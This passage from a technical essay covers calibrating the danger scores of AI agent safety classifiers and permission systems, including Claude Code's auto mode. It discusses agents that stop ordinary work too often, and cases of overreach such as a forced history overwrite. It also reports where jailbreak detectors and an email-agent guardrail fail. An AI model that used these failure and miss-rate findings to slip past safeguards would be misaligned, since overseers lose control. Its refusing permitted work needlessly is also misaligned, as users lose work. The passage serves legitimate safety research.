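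In 2021, Sipka and colleagues compared the formula with retraining. They tested image classifiers on a different mix of classes from the one used in training, with the new proportions known. They either corrected the classifier's outputs, using its average prediction as the learned prior, or trained a new classifier on examples drawn in the test set's proportions.

| Image set and change of mix | No correction | Retrained | Corrected by formula |
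|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, uneven to even | 31.7% | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR100, even to uneven | 63.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1% | 25.0% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3% | 30.0% | 37.3% |

The second row is closest to an agent trained on enriched data, because its training set over-represented the rare classes. Retraining helped there, but the formula helped more. In the other rows, retraining was no better than leaving the classifier alone, and usually worse, probably because the new sampler had to repeat the same few rare images.

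The comparison is limited because Sipka and colleagues retrained only once per data set, while the other figures are averages over five or ten runs. The networks were also small by today's standards, so the same gaps may not appear in a language model. Nor did they test a short final stage of training, which would keep what the model had already learned. Despite these limits, the formula is practical because the developer only has to change one number when the base rate changes.

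### Synthetic hazards

The experiments above changed how often each class appeared by selecting from existing cases. Developers who need more hazards than they have often create new ones, and the formula has performed badly in at least one test on that kind of data.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (June 2026), Liu tested the formula on data enriched with SMOTE, a common method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. Liu took five public tables in which the rare class made up 1.4% to 35% of cases, used SMOTE to raise that share to 50%, trained gradient-boosted decision trees, and measured calibration error on untouched data. This error is the average gap between scores and observed frequencies across ten score ranges, weighted by the number of cases in each. Liu compared the formula with isotonic regression, which uses labelled held-out data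 to fit a rising step curve from raw scores to observed frequencies.

| Scores | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SMOTE data, no correction | 0.090 | 0.863 |
| After the formula | 0.096 | 0.863 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.835 |

AUC is the chance that a random rare case scores higher than a random common one. The formula can't change AUC, and it didn't improve calibration. Calibration error rose slightly overall, by an amount within chance, but on one data set of incomes it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression removed most of the error but made the ranking somewhat worse. It can't reverse the order of two cases, but it can give them the same score, and Liu had to hold back 30% of the training data to fit it.

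Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, so the shift is no longer pure label shift. Alsulaimawi reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Dropping common cases at random preserves the likelihood ratio on average, while interpolated examples distort it, and the distortion disappears only as the number of real rare cases grows without limit. Two other figures in Liu's study complicate the explanation.

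The boosted trees already had a calibration error of 0.082 before any oversampling. Boosting tends to produce overconfident predictions, so most of the error that the formula failed to remove did not come from SMOTE.

The other concerns the income data. When Liu balanced the classes by dropping common cases, the error averaged over two kinds of model rose from 0.022 to 0.123. Balancing them with SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. Both training sets were half rare cases, so if the label share had determined the learned prior, both should have inflated the scores by about the same amount. The SMOTE models evidently learned a base rate for real cases much closer to the true one. Liu's formula still used 50% as the learned prior, so it probably pushed nearly correct scores far too low.

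None of this work involved agents or language models, so applying it to them is an inference. Like SMOTE examples, synthetic hazard scenarios are built from a limited number of real ones. They may also contain signs that they are staged, such as tidy file names or a single glaring instruction. A model that learns to associate these signs with danger can keep a much lower danger prior for real situations. Suppose the example agent learned a base rate of 20% from its training data but behaves as if the rate were 2% in real sessions. The correct constant would then be −3.0. A developer who applied −5.52 would make the odds of danger 12 times too low, and the agent would start to miss hazards it used to catch.

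Liu's remedy was labelled data from the real population, which a developer with rare hazards lacks. Isotonic regression especially needs many examples of both classes. Platt scaling has just two parameters, a slope and a constant applied to the log-odds, and in Liu's averages over both kinds of tree model it had a slightly lower error than isotonic regression, 0.021 against 0.025. As a compromise, a developer could first fit Platt scaling on a set like Anthropic's test set for Claude Code, which had 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 0.5% hazards. The developer could then use the formula to correct only for the drop from 0.5% to 0.1%, which means adding a constant of −1.65 to the log-odds. Because the hazards in the set are real, the fit would deal with both overconfidence and giveaways, as far as 52 cases allow. But the developer couldn't also use those cases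 to measure the miss rate.

### Label words and refusal tokens

A language model used as a classifier usually answers in words. If the developer can see the probabilities of the possible next words, they can calculate a danger score by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe". The formula applies to this score too.

A language model's prior over label words depends on how common each word is, as well as on the share of hazards in its training data. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with a favourable film review. The model gives "bad" a probability of 0.03 and "amazing" only 0.02, so it misclassifies the review. Dividing each probability by how likely the word is regardless of the review gives 8 for "amazing" and 0.6 for "bad".

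They tested two ways of finding the right weights without labels. One uses the probabilities the model gives for an empty input. The other, which they call prior matching, adjusts the weights until the average prediction over a set of unlabelled texts equals a chosen base rate. They ran Google's FlanT5 on six tasks with many combinations of prompts and label words. On one set of film reviews, average accuracy was 85.4% with raw probabilities, 92.1% with the empty input and 93.1% with prior matching. The best weights they could find with labels gave 93.5%. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, prior matching raised accuracy from 45.2% to 78.5%.

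Estienne (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, did something similar with the older GPT-2 XL. The simple version takes the model's average output on unlabelled queries as its learned prior, then divides the scores by that prior and multiplies them by the real class shares. An iterative version finds the constants that make the corrected scores average to those shares, and gives the same answer as Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. On three of four tasks, as few as ten queries were enough to improve on the raw model. Calibration that also used labels to fit the slope did better still.

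Estienne found little difference between the two versions, but most of the tasks had classes of roughly similar size. The versions give different results when hazards are rare. The example classifier's scores average 4.5% on real actions, so the simple version would use 4.5% as the learned prior and arrive at a constant of −3.9. A raw score of 90% would then become 16%. Given enough data, the iterative version and prior matching would both arrive at −5.52, which turns 90% into 3.5%. But if a sample of 1,000 actions happened to contain no hazards, both methods would raise the scores of safe actions until those averaged 0.1%.

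A model that acts or refuses without first giving a verdict has no label words to reweight. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, provide an equivalent by training the model to begin every reply with a special marker, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The probability of the refusal marker then works as a score that a developer can compare with a cut-off. The developer can also add a constant to the marker's logit, which is the same operation as the base-rate correction.

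Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless requests that resembled ones it should refuse. When the model used a separate marker for each of five reasons to refuse, adding 4 to the logits of two markers raised its F1 score from 0.935 to 0.943. F1 combines the share of requests the model should refuse that it did refuse with the share of its refusals that were correct. Lowering the cut-offs for the same two markers raised F1 to 0.946 and barely affected harmless requests. With a single marker for all refusals, a low cut-off increased wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. An agent with a marker for each kind of hazard could use the many-class formula in the same way.

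These adjustments made the model refuse more, but an agent with an inflated danger prior needs to refuse less, and the marker has less control in that direction. The model still refused in 46 of the 323 cases (14%) where it had produced the marker for an ordinary answer. In a separate experiment on questions about dates, no cut-off brought wrongful refusals below about 35%, because the model had also learned from general chat data to refuse without using the marker, and correcting the marker doesn't prevent those refusals.

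The marker's probability isn't quite a danger score either. Jain and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce one measure of its calibration error from 0.13 to 0.08, but they measured how well the probability predicted the model's own refusals, not whether the requests deserved refusal. A learned tendency to refuse may already reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be, as an agent's action preferences do. A developer would have to check the marker against labelled hazards before applying the formula.

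### When only text is available

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. Asking the same question several times and counting the answers gives a score, but it is far too rough for this purpose. If all five of five answers are "unsafe", the raw score could be 99.99%, but it could also be as low as 55%. The correction turns the first into 98% and the second into 0.5%. Repeated answers also tend to agree. Jain and colleagues asked their model each question five times, and in 87% of cases it refused all five times or answered all five times.

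Treating the verdict itself as the evidence is better. The likelihood ratio of an "unsafe" verdict is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and neither rate changes under label shift. For Claude Code's full permission system, the ratio is 83% ÷ 0.4%, or about 208. At a base rate of 0.1%, an action the system blocks has a 17% chance of being a hazard, and an action it allows has about a 0.02% chance.

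Correction can't help when a model gives an unreliable verdict with no score. The guard model that Zheng and colleagues trained with extra safe cases flagged 76.2% of unsafe cases and 15.5% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5. By the same calculation, its "unsafe" verdict in the example deployment would mean a 0.5% chance of a hazard. Without a score, the developer can't tell which few alarms deserve attention.

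Asking the model for a graded verdict recovers some of the lost detail. If it can answer "safe", "doubtful", "dangerous" or "certainly dangerous", each grade has its own likelihood ratio, which the developer can measure by dividing the share of hazards that receive the grade by the share of safe actions that do. If 40% of hazards and 0.01% of safe actions received the top grade, its likelihood ratio would be 4,000. At a base rate of 1 hazard in 1,000 actions, an action with that grade would have an 80% chance of being a hazard. But the developer would need a very large sample of safe actions to confirm the 0.01% rate, since even 10,000 of them would produce the top grade only about once.

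## Resetting the threshold for stopping or asking

Instead of correcting the danger score, a developer can leave it alone and move the threshold. The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. In the example, a needless stop costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 100. If p is the true probability of a hazard, going ahead costs 100p on average and stopping costs 1 − p, so stopping is cheaper when

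p > 1 ÷ (1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1%

Elkan gives a general version, which allows for costs even when the agent decides correctly:

threshold = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is how much worse it is to stop a safe action than to let it run, and B is how much worse it is to let a hazard run than to stop it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to B, so the developer has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed hazard.

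The 1% threshold (exactly 1/101, or odds of 1 to 100) applies to true probabilities, so a developer who keeps the raw score has to convert the threshold. Training on enriched data multiplied the odds by about 250, so the threshold becomes raw odds of 2.5 to 1, or a raw score of 0.71. The agent still stops for an action with a raw score of 0.9, which has a 3.5% real probability of being a hazard, but no longer stops for one with a raw score of 0.5, where the real probability is 0.4%.

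| Cost of a missed hazard (a needless stop costs 1) | Threshold on the true probability | Same threshold on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The raw cut-off also depends on the real base rate. For a cost of 100, it would be 0.56 if the rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and 0.83 if the rate were 0.05%.

### Where moving the threshold falls short

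For a single stop-or-go decision with one kind of hazard and fixed penalties for errors, stopping at a raw score of 0.71 has the same effect as adding the constant to the log-odds and stopping at a corrected probability of 1%. The corrected score is easier to work with when there are more options, more users or changing penalties.

Suppose the agent can go ahead, ask a person or refuse. A hazard that gets through is a loss of 100. Asking is a loss of 1, and the person catches 80% of hazards. Refusing is a loss of 5 in missed work, but lets no hazards through. If the probability of a hazard is p, the expected losses are 100p for going ahead, 1 + 20p for asking and 5 for refusing. Going ahead has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1.25%, asking when p is between 1.25% and 20%, and refusing when p is above 20%. These limits correspond to raw scores of 0.76 and 0.984, which change whenever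 the base rate does.

The costs can also differ from one action to the next. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it isn't. A bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes 15%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes 4%. An agent that makes payments would need a different cut-off for every amount, which is simpler to calculate from true probabilities than from inflated ones.

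Several systems may rely on the same score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes security products that use one score to decide when to block, raise an alert or escalate. Retraining the detector changes its raw scores and breaks all of these cut-offs. Berlin converts each new model's scores to a fixed scale of false-alarm rates, on which 0.3 always means that 1% of harmless cases score at least that high and 0.5 means 0.1%. This scale stays valid when hazards become more or less common, but it cannot be compared directly with costs because it does not give the probability of a hazard.

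One advantage of the simple threshold is that the model's scores don't have to be fully calibrated. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a well-calibrated score works for any weighting of false alarms against misses, while a single fixed decision only requires that cases scored above the threshold have a true risk above it and cases scored below it have a true risk below it. If the base rate is uncertain, the score has to be reliable over the range in which the threshold might fall. For the example agent, with a base rate between 0.05% and 0.2%, that range is 0.56 to 0.83. Errors in raw scores near 99% badly distort corrected probabilities but don't affect this decision.

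### Keeping the inflated prior as a safety margin

Some people would leave the danger prior inflated on purpose, since a miss is so much worse than a needless stop. In a similar argument from evolutionary psychology, Haselton and Nettle (2006) predict in *The Paranoid Optimist* that when one kind of error has consistently been more harmful than the other, natural selection will have favored a bias towards the less harmful error. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, likewise argue that biases in thought or behavior can improve decisions when information is uncertain and some errors are worse than others.

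McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that this argument conflates biased behavior with biased belief. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, biased behavior is justified, but biased belief isn't. People cough at many harmless irritants because coughing takes little effort and disease can do serious harm, and this doesn't require the body to misjudge how common disease is. Similarly, someone who has to be ready when an approaching object arrives does better to estimate the time accurately and prepare early than to believe it will arrive sooner than it will. In the example, the threshold of 1/101 already makes the agent stop when an action is 98% likely to be safe. Because that threshold accounts for the harm of a miss, an inflated prior would count the same harm twice.

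Keeping the learned prior has the same effect as weighting a miss at about 25,000 instead of 100. Nobody chose that weight. It depends only on how many hazards the developers happened to generate, and it differs between kinds of hazard. In the earlier example, training inflates the odds of a destructive command about 200 times and the odds of a data leak about 600 times, so the agent would be three times as cautious about leaks without a good reason.

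US regulators had the same argument over cancer risks in the 1980s. *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser, criticised agencies for building caution into their estimates of risk. If an estimate is the product of five factors and an assessor doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. Uneven caution can also reverse priorities. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators who act on the estimates will increase total risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected that officials who knew the estimates were inflated would start discounting them, much as users stop reading an agent's warnings.

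Their solution was to estimate risks as accurately as possible and put any extra caution into the weight given to each outcome. According to the Cato Institute, the US government's 1990 Regulatory Program similarly treated a safety margin as a value judgment that officials should make openly and assessors shouldn't hide in their figures. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. That dispute is about facts, and a developer can use a calibration plot to check whether an agent overestimates risk.

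Uncertainty about the base rate justifies some extra caution. To work out how much, a developer can average the possible risks, weighting each by its probability, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend. If the developer is 90% sure that the real base rate is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%, the average is 0.19%, and the raw cut-off falls from 0.71 to 0.57. A developer who wants a further margin can raise the penalty for a miss, a choice that other people can see and dispute. Raising it from 100 to 200 would put the cut-off at 0.56 if the base rate were known to be 0.1%.

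The best remaining case for an inflated prior comes from McKay and Efferson themselves, who accept that a biased belief can help if something prevents an accurate one. A developer who has no usable score and no estimate of the real base rate is in roughly that position, so it seems reasonable to leave the developer's agent overcautious until someone has measured both.

### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

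The cost-based threshold relies on accurate probabilities, which many models don't provide. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme even though they tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding their threshold by experiment. When hazards are rare, the easiest quantity to fix by experiment is the false-alarm rate, because safe actions are plentiful:

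1. Collect actions from real use and remove any hazards.
2. Score the remaining safe actions with the model, exactly as it will run in deployment.
3. Choose the share of safe actions that the agent may stop, say 0.4%.
4. Set the threshold at the score that only that share of the safe actions exceed.

With 10,000 safe actions and a target false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the agent would stop only when an action scores higher than at least 9,960 of them. The developer doesn't need to know the learned base rate or the real one, and the scores don't have to be calibrated.

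Removing the hazards matters because they cluster among the highest scores. If 8 of the 40 highest scores belong to hazards, only 32 needless stops remain above the threshold. The actual false-alarm rate is then 0.32%, and the agent misses more hazards than necessary because the threshold is too high.

Berlin estimates that a developer needs about 4 ÷ (r²f) safe cases to get within a fraction r of a target false-alarm rate f. Getting within a quarter of the target takes 6,400 cases if the target is 1%, and 64,000 if it is 0.1%. Berlin tested the approach on credit-card fraud, fitting the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on another 139,315. For targets from 10% down to 0.1%, the measured rates were within 2.3% of the target in relative terms.

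This method doesn't account for the harm a missed hazard would cause. A developer who picks 0.4% is deciding how much interruption users will put up with, and needs labelled hazards to measure how many the agent will miss at that setting.

Conformal calibration is a version of this procedure with a guarantee for finite samples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen email for phishing. They score n legitimate emails that they haven't used for anything else, then calculate for each new email

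p-value = (1 + number of the n emails that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

The system intervenes if the p-value is no higher than the target rate. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which makes the new legitimate email's score equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The score therefore has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%. Ties can only make the system less likely to intervene. With 2,000 emails and a target of 1%, the system intervenes when no more than 19 of them score as high as the new one. With fewer than 99 emails, it could never intervene at that target.

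The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 2,000, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

Bista and colleagues compared this rule with the usual method of tuning thresholds on a validation set, aiming for 1% false alarms with both.

| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, usual threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, usual threshold | Detection, conformal |
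|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models gave round scores such as 0.9 and 0.95, so there were only about ten places to put a threshold. Both models are older, but this problem is likely to affect any model that writes out its own danger score. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't help, because neither can separate cases with the same score. For GPT-4o, the only threshold that met the target was so high that the model missed nearly half of the malicious email. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%.

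The same p-values can support several responses. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its p-value is above 0.10, send it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, escalate it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and reversibly block it below 0.005. At most 1% of legitimate emails should reach a specialist or be blocked. They didn't test the method on agents.

### When a threshold meets new traffic

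Both methods assume that the safe cases used to set the threshold resemble the safe cases in deployment. If they don't, the conformal bound on the false-alarm rate rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. With a target of 1% and an ε of 0.2, the method guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 21%.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how large the error can be. They studied five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Four detectors read signals inside the language model, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unusual the text is. They set each detector's threshold to stop 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of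 prompts typed by real users. The table gives the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector stopped, for four language models.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

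Nineteen of the 20 rates are above 5%, and five are above 20%. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 are higher. The one detector that stayed under 5%, HiddenDetect on Mistral, caught only 3.7% of the jailbreaks. Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real prompts.

These failures reflect a difference between the curated harmless prompts and the real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, the curated prompts scored lower, partly because these detectors also used Dolly prompts as their examples of harmless text. A change in how common jailbreaks are can't explain the failures, since a false-alarm rate is measured only on harmless cases.

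Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of its apparent performance had come from stopping far more prompts than intended. Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect on detection. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

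Hazard-enriched data could cause the opposite error. Developers often write its safe cases to resemble hazards, so these cases probably score higher than safe actions in real use. A threshold that stops 1% of them would stop less than 1% of real safe actions and miss more hazards than necessary. Either way, the safe cases used to set the threshold have to come from real use.

Even traffic from real use can change when users start giving the agent new tasks. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail for email agents that raises an alert when a reply closely resembles messages the agent has retrieved. It is meant to catch planted instructions that spread from one agent to another. Xiao set its threshold so that it raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies, then tried it on 192 more that used new request templates and record formats. It raised false alerts on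 15 replies from one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, and on 69 from another, GPT-6.1 Sol. The higher threshold also reduced the number of harmful Luna replies that it caught from 11 of 19 to 1. (Sol produced no harmful replies.)

In an earlier trial, where the new replies used the same templates as the old ones, the recalibrated threshold raised no false alerts but missed all 13 harmful replies. The score measures copying, so at the default threshold the guardrail flagged every reply that correctly quoted a message or reused a template as the user had asked. No threshold can separate harmful replies from legitimate ones, because the score ranks so many legitimate replies higher.

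### Claude Code's auto mode

The permission system in Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic measured its false alarms on natural traffic, using 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. However, it isn't an example of prior correction, because the classifier is a general-purpose model that follows written rules (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system), and no one adjusted a learned base rate.

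Anthropic sets its threshold through the wording of the prompt, which is the same for the cautious fast pass and the slower pass except for the final instruction. Adding the slower pass cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions that reach the classifier are hazards, and a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 100, as before.

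| Check | Needless stops | Missed hazards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fast pass alone | 8,492 | 6.6 | 9,152 |
| Both passes | 400 | 17 | 2,100 |

With these weights on misses and false alarms, the fast pass alone is hardly better than no check, even though it misses the fewest hazards. It would become the better choice if a miss were more than about 780 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio is plausible, since a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads only to a retry. The miss rates are also imprecise because they come from only 52 cases. But false alarms add up over a long task, so even a rate of 0.4% per action can interrupt a sizeable share of sessions.

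A lower threshold might not prevent many of the remaining misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

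Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request's text with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

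The study probably overstates the difference somewhat. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and the study didn't compare how often people and auto mode stop safe actions. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026.

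The testers' results also change the calculation for an agent that can go ahead, ask or refuse. If the person catches only 13.6% of hazards instead of 80%, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 86.4p, where p is the chance of a hazard, and it is never the lowest of the three. The agent should go ahead when p is below 5% and refuse when it is above. With these losses, asking is worthwhile only if the person catches more than 20% of hazards. People may well do better when the agent asks less often or asks about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it shows them.

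## A final training stage on data at natural frequency

Adding a constant or moving a threshold requires a score, and many agents act without producing one. Their caution comes from the same weights they use to write code and send messages. A developer can still change the base rate such an agent assumes by training it briefly on natural-frequency data after it has trained on enriched data. The enriched data contain enough hazards for the agent to learn what they look like, and the final stage teaches it how rarely they occur.

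A final stage on natural-frequency data only makes sense if the model can learn how rare hazards are much faster than it learned to recognize them, because these data contain so few hazards. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, and some evidence from image classifiers.

### Why the base rate moves quickly

Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence and a constant, called the output bias, to get its log-odds, then converts these to a danger score p. Let y be 1 for a hazard and 0 for a safe case. The slope of the log-loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y. Changing the bias changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the slope is the same for the bias. Averaging over all the cases gives

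gradient on the output bias = average danger score − observed share of hazards

In the example, the classifier's scores average 4.5% on real actions, but only 0.1% of those actions are hazards. The average gradient for the bias is therefore 4.4 percentage points, and nearly every case lowers the bias. Updates to the weights that detect particular kinds of evidence are less consistent and partly cancel out.

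| Change in the output bias so far | Average danger score on real actions | Gradient, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| −2 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| −4 | 0.31% | 0.21 |
| −5.52 | 0.10% | 0 |

The gradient shrinks as the average score approaches the true rate. With plain gradient descent, going from −2 to −4 takes about four times as long as going from 0 to −2. Optimizers like Adam, which scale each step by the size of recent gradients, reduce this difference.

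Many language models have no output bias, so their weights have to produce the shift. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves that linear networks with a bias in the input layer always learn the average of their outputs first. It also reports the same early behavior in more complex networks and shows that correlations in the input data can produce it without a bias term. These results come from networks trained from scratch, so applying them to a final training stage is an inference.

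Sulc and Matas (2018), in *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors*, trained a 32-layer image network on a subset of CIFAR-100 with uneven class shares, then fine-tuned it on the full set, which has 500 images of each of its 100 classes. Throughout fine-tuning, they tested the network on an even set of images, with and without a correction for the old class shares. The correction helped for the first few steps, but the network's effective priors changed so fast that the correction was soon out of date. This was a single small network moving from uneven classes to even ones, whereas an overcautious agent has to move to a rate of 1 in 1,000.

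A developer therefore has to measure the learned prior again after any final stage. If the stage has already corrected the prior and the developer still adds −5.52 to the log-odds, an action with a true 50% chance of being a hazard will get a score of 0.4%.

### What training can add to the formula

Under label shift, an ideal final stage gives a classifier exactly the same scores as the logit adjustment formula. A classifier that learned the true probabilities in both data sets would end up with its old log-odds minus 5.52. If the developer trains only the output bias, the two methods are almost identical, because gradient descent then estimates only this constant.

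For a classifier with a usable score, a short calculation can correct the prior faster than extra training, and Sipka and colleagues' comparison suggests that extra training can also give worse results. Extra training is worthwhile for an agent with no score, or when synthetic hazards have taught the model likelihood ratios that are wrong for real hazards.

The formula also provides a good check on the training. Under label shift, a plot of the log-odds after the final stage against those before it should be a line parallel to the diagonal and 5.52 below it. Cases far from the line need a closer look, because the model may have learned that real branch deletions look different from staged ones, or it may have forgotten something.

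### Retraining only the last layer

Lee, Park and Kim introduced two-phase training in 2016 to classify photographs of plankton. In *Two-phase training mitigates class imbalance for camera trap image classification with CNNs* (2021), Malik, Wouters and colleagues applied it to 194,000 photographs of animals in the Serengeti. The three most common of the 52 classes made up just under 75% of the images. In the first phase, they trained the network on a more even selection. In the second, they froze everything except the classification layers and trained those on the original, uneven data.

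They evened out the classes in four ways: duplicating images of rare species, dropping images of common ones, and two combinations of these. F1 here is averaged over species, with each species weighted equally.

| First-phase data | Accuracy after phase 1 | Accuracy after phase 2 | F1 after phase 1 | F1 after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no second phase | 85.3% | – | 0.394 | – |
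| Rare species duplicated | 83.3% | 85.3% | 0.384 | 0.401 |
| Common species dropped | 80.1% | 84.9% | 0.368 | 0.415 |
| Both, moderate | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.418 | 0.409 |
| Both, strong | 73.4% | 80.7% | 0.362 | 0.400 |

The second phase restored most of the lost accuracy. It also raised F1 in three of the four versions, even though rare species were rare again in the training data. This is probably because the network stopped mistaking common animals for rare ones, the same error an agent makes when it mistakes ordinary work for a hazard. All four versions finished with a higher F1 than the network trained only on the original data, so the networks seem to have kept something they learned in the first phase.

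The gains are small, and Malik and colleagues trained each version only once. When they had dropped common species from the first phase, the second phase also introduced images the network had never seen, so some of the improvement may have come from those new images rather than the change in frequency.

### Ten hazards in 10,000 actions

A sample of 10,000 natural actions from the example deployment would contain about 10 hazards, but chance could easily make the count anywhere from 4 to 17. The model would then learn a base rate between 0.04% and 0.17%. This much error in the base rate is tolerable, because the model's log-odds would be off by less than 1 after a correction of more than 5.

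The model's ability to recognize hazards is at greater risk. The same sample would contain about 10 safe recursive deletes and, 95% of the time, no hazardous one. A model that fits this sample closely will learn that such deletes are always safe, though they are five times as common among hazards as among safe actions. Suppose a delete comes with independent evidence, such as a vague request, whose likelihood ratio is 4. The combined ratio is 20, which gives a 2% chance of a hazard, and the agent should stop. A model that gives the delete no weight puts the chance at 0.4% and goes ahead. If there are ten equally common kinds of hazard, the sample will on average be missing nearly four of them.

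The data also needs accurate labels. A developer who assumes that all 10,000 actions are safe trains the model to treat about 10 real hazards as safe. Because no actions are labeled hazardous, the gradient on the bias never reaches zero, and the danger scores keep falling as long as training continues.

Weighting avoids most of this. The developer keeps the enriched data but multiplies the loss on each hazard by 0.1%/20%, or 1/200, and the loss on each safe case by 99.9%/80%, or about 1.25. In a million enriched actions, the 200,000 hazards then count as 1,000 and the 800,000 safe cases as 999,000. The average pull on the bias is the same as in natural data, but it comes from 200 times as many different hazards and varies much less between training steps. With 32 natural actions per step, a hazard appears about once every 31 steps and causes a large update. With 32 weighted actions, each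 step includes about 6 hazards that each have a small effect, and the variance of their total weight is about 1/250 as large.

But the weights can't make staged cases look real, so the model may still give ordinary work the wrong score. As a compromise, the developer can train on 9,990 real safe actions at full weight and 2,000 stored hazards at 1/200 weight each, so that hazards count as 10 cases in 10,000. The few real hazards are then kept for testing. The developer should also add some staged safe cases. Otherwise every hazard is staged and every safe action is real, so the model can score well by detecting the staging.

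### Which layers to train, and when to stop

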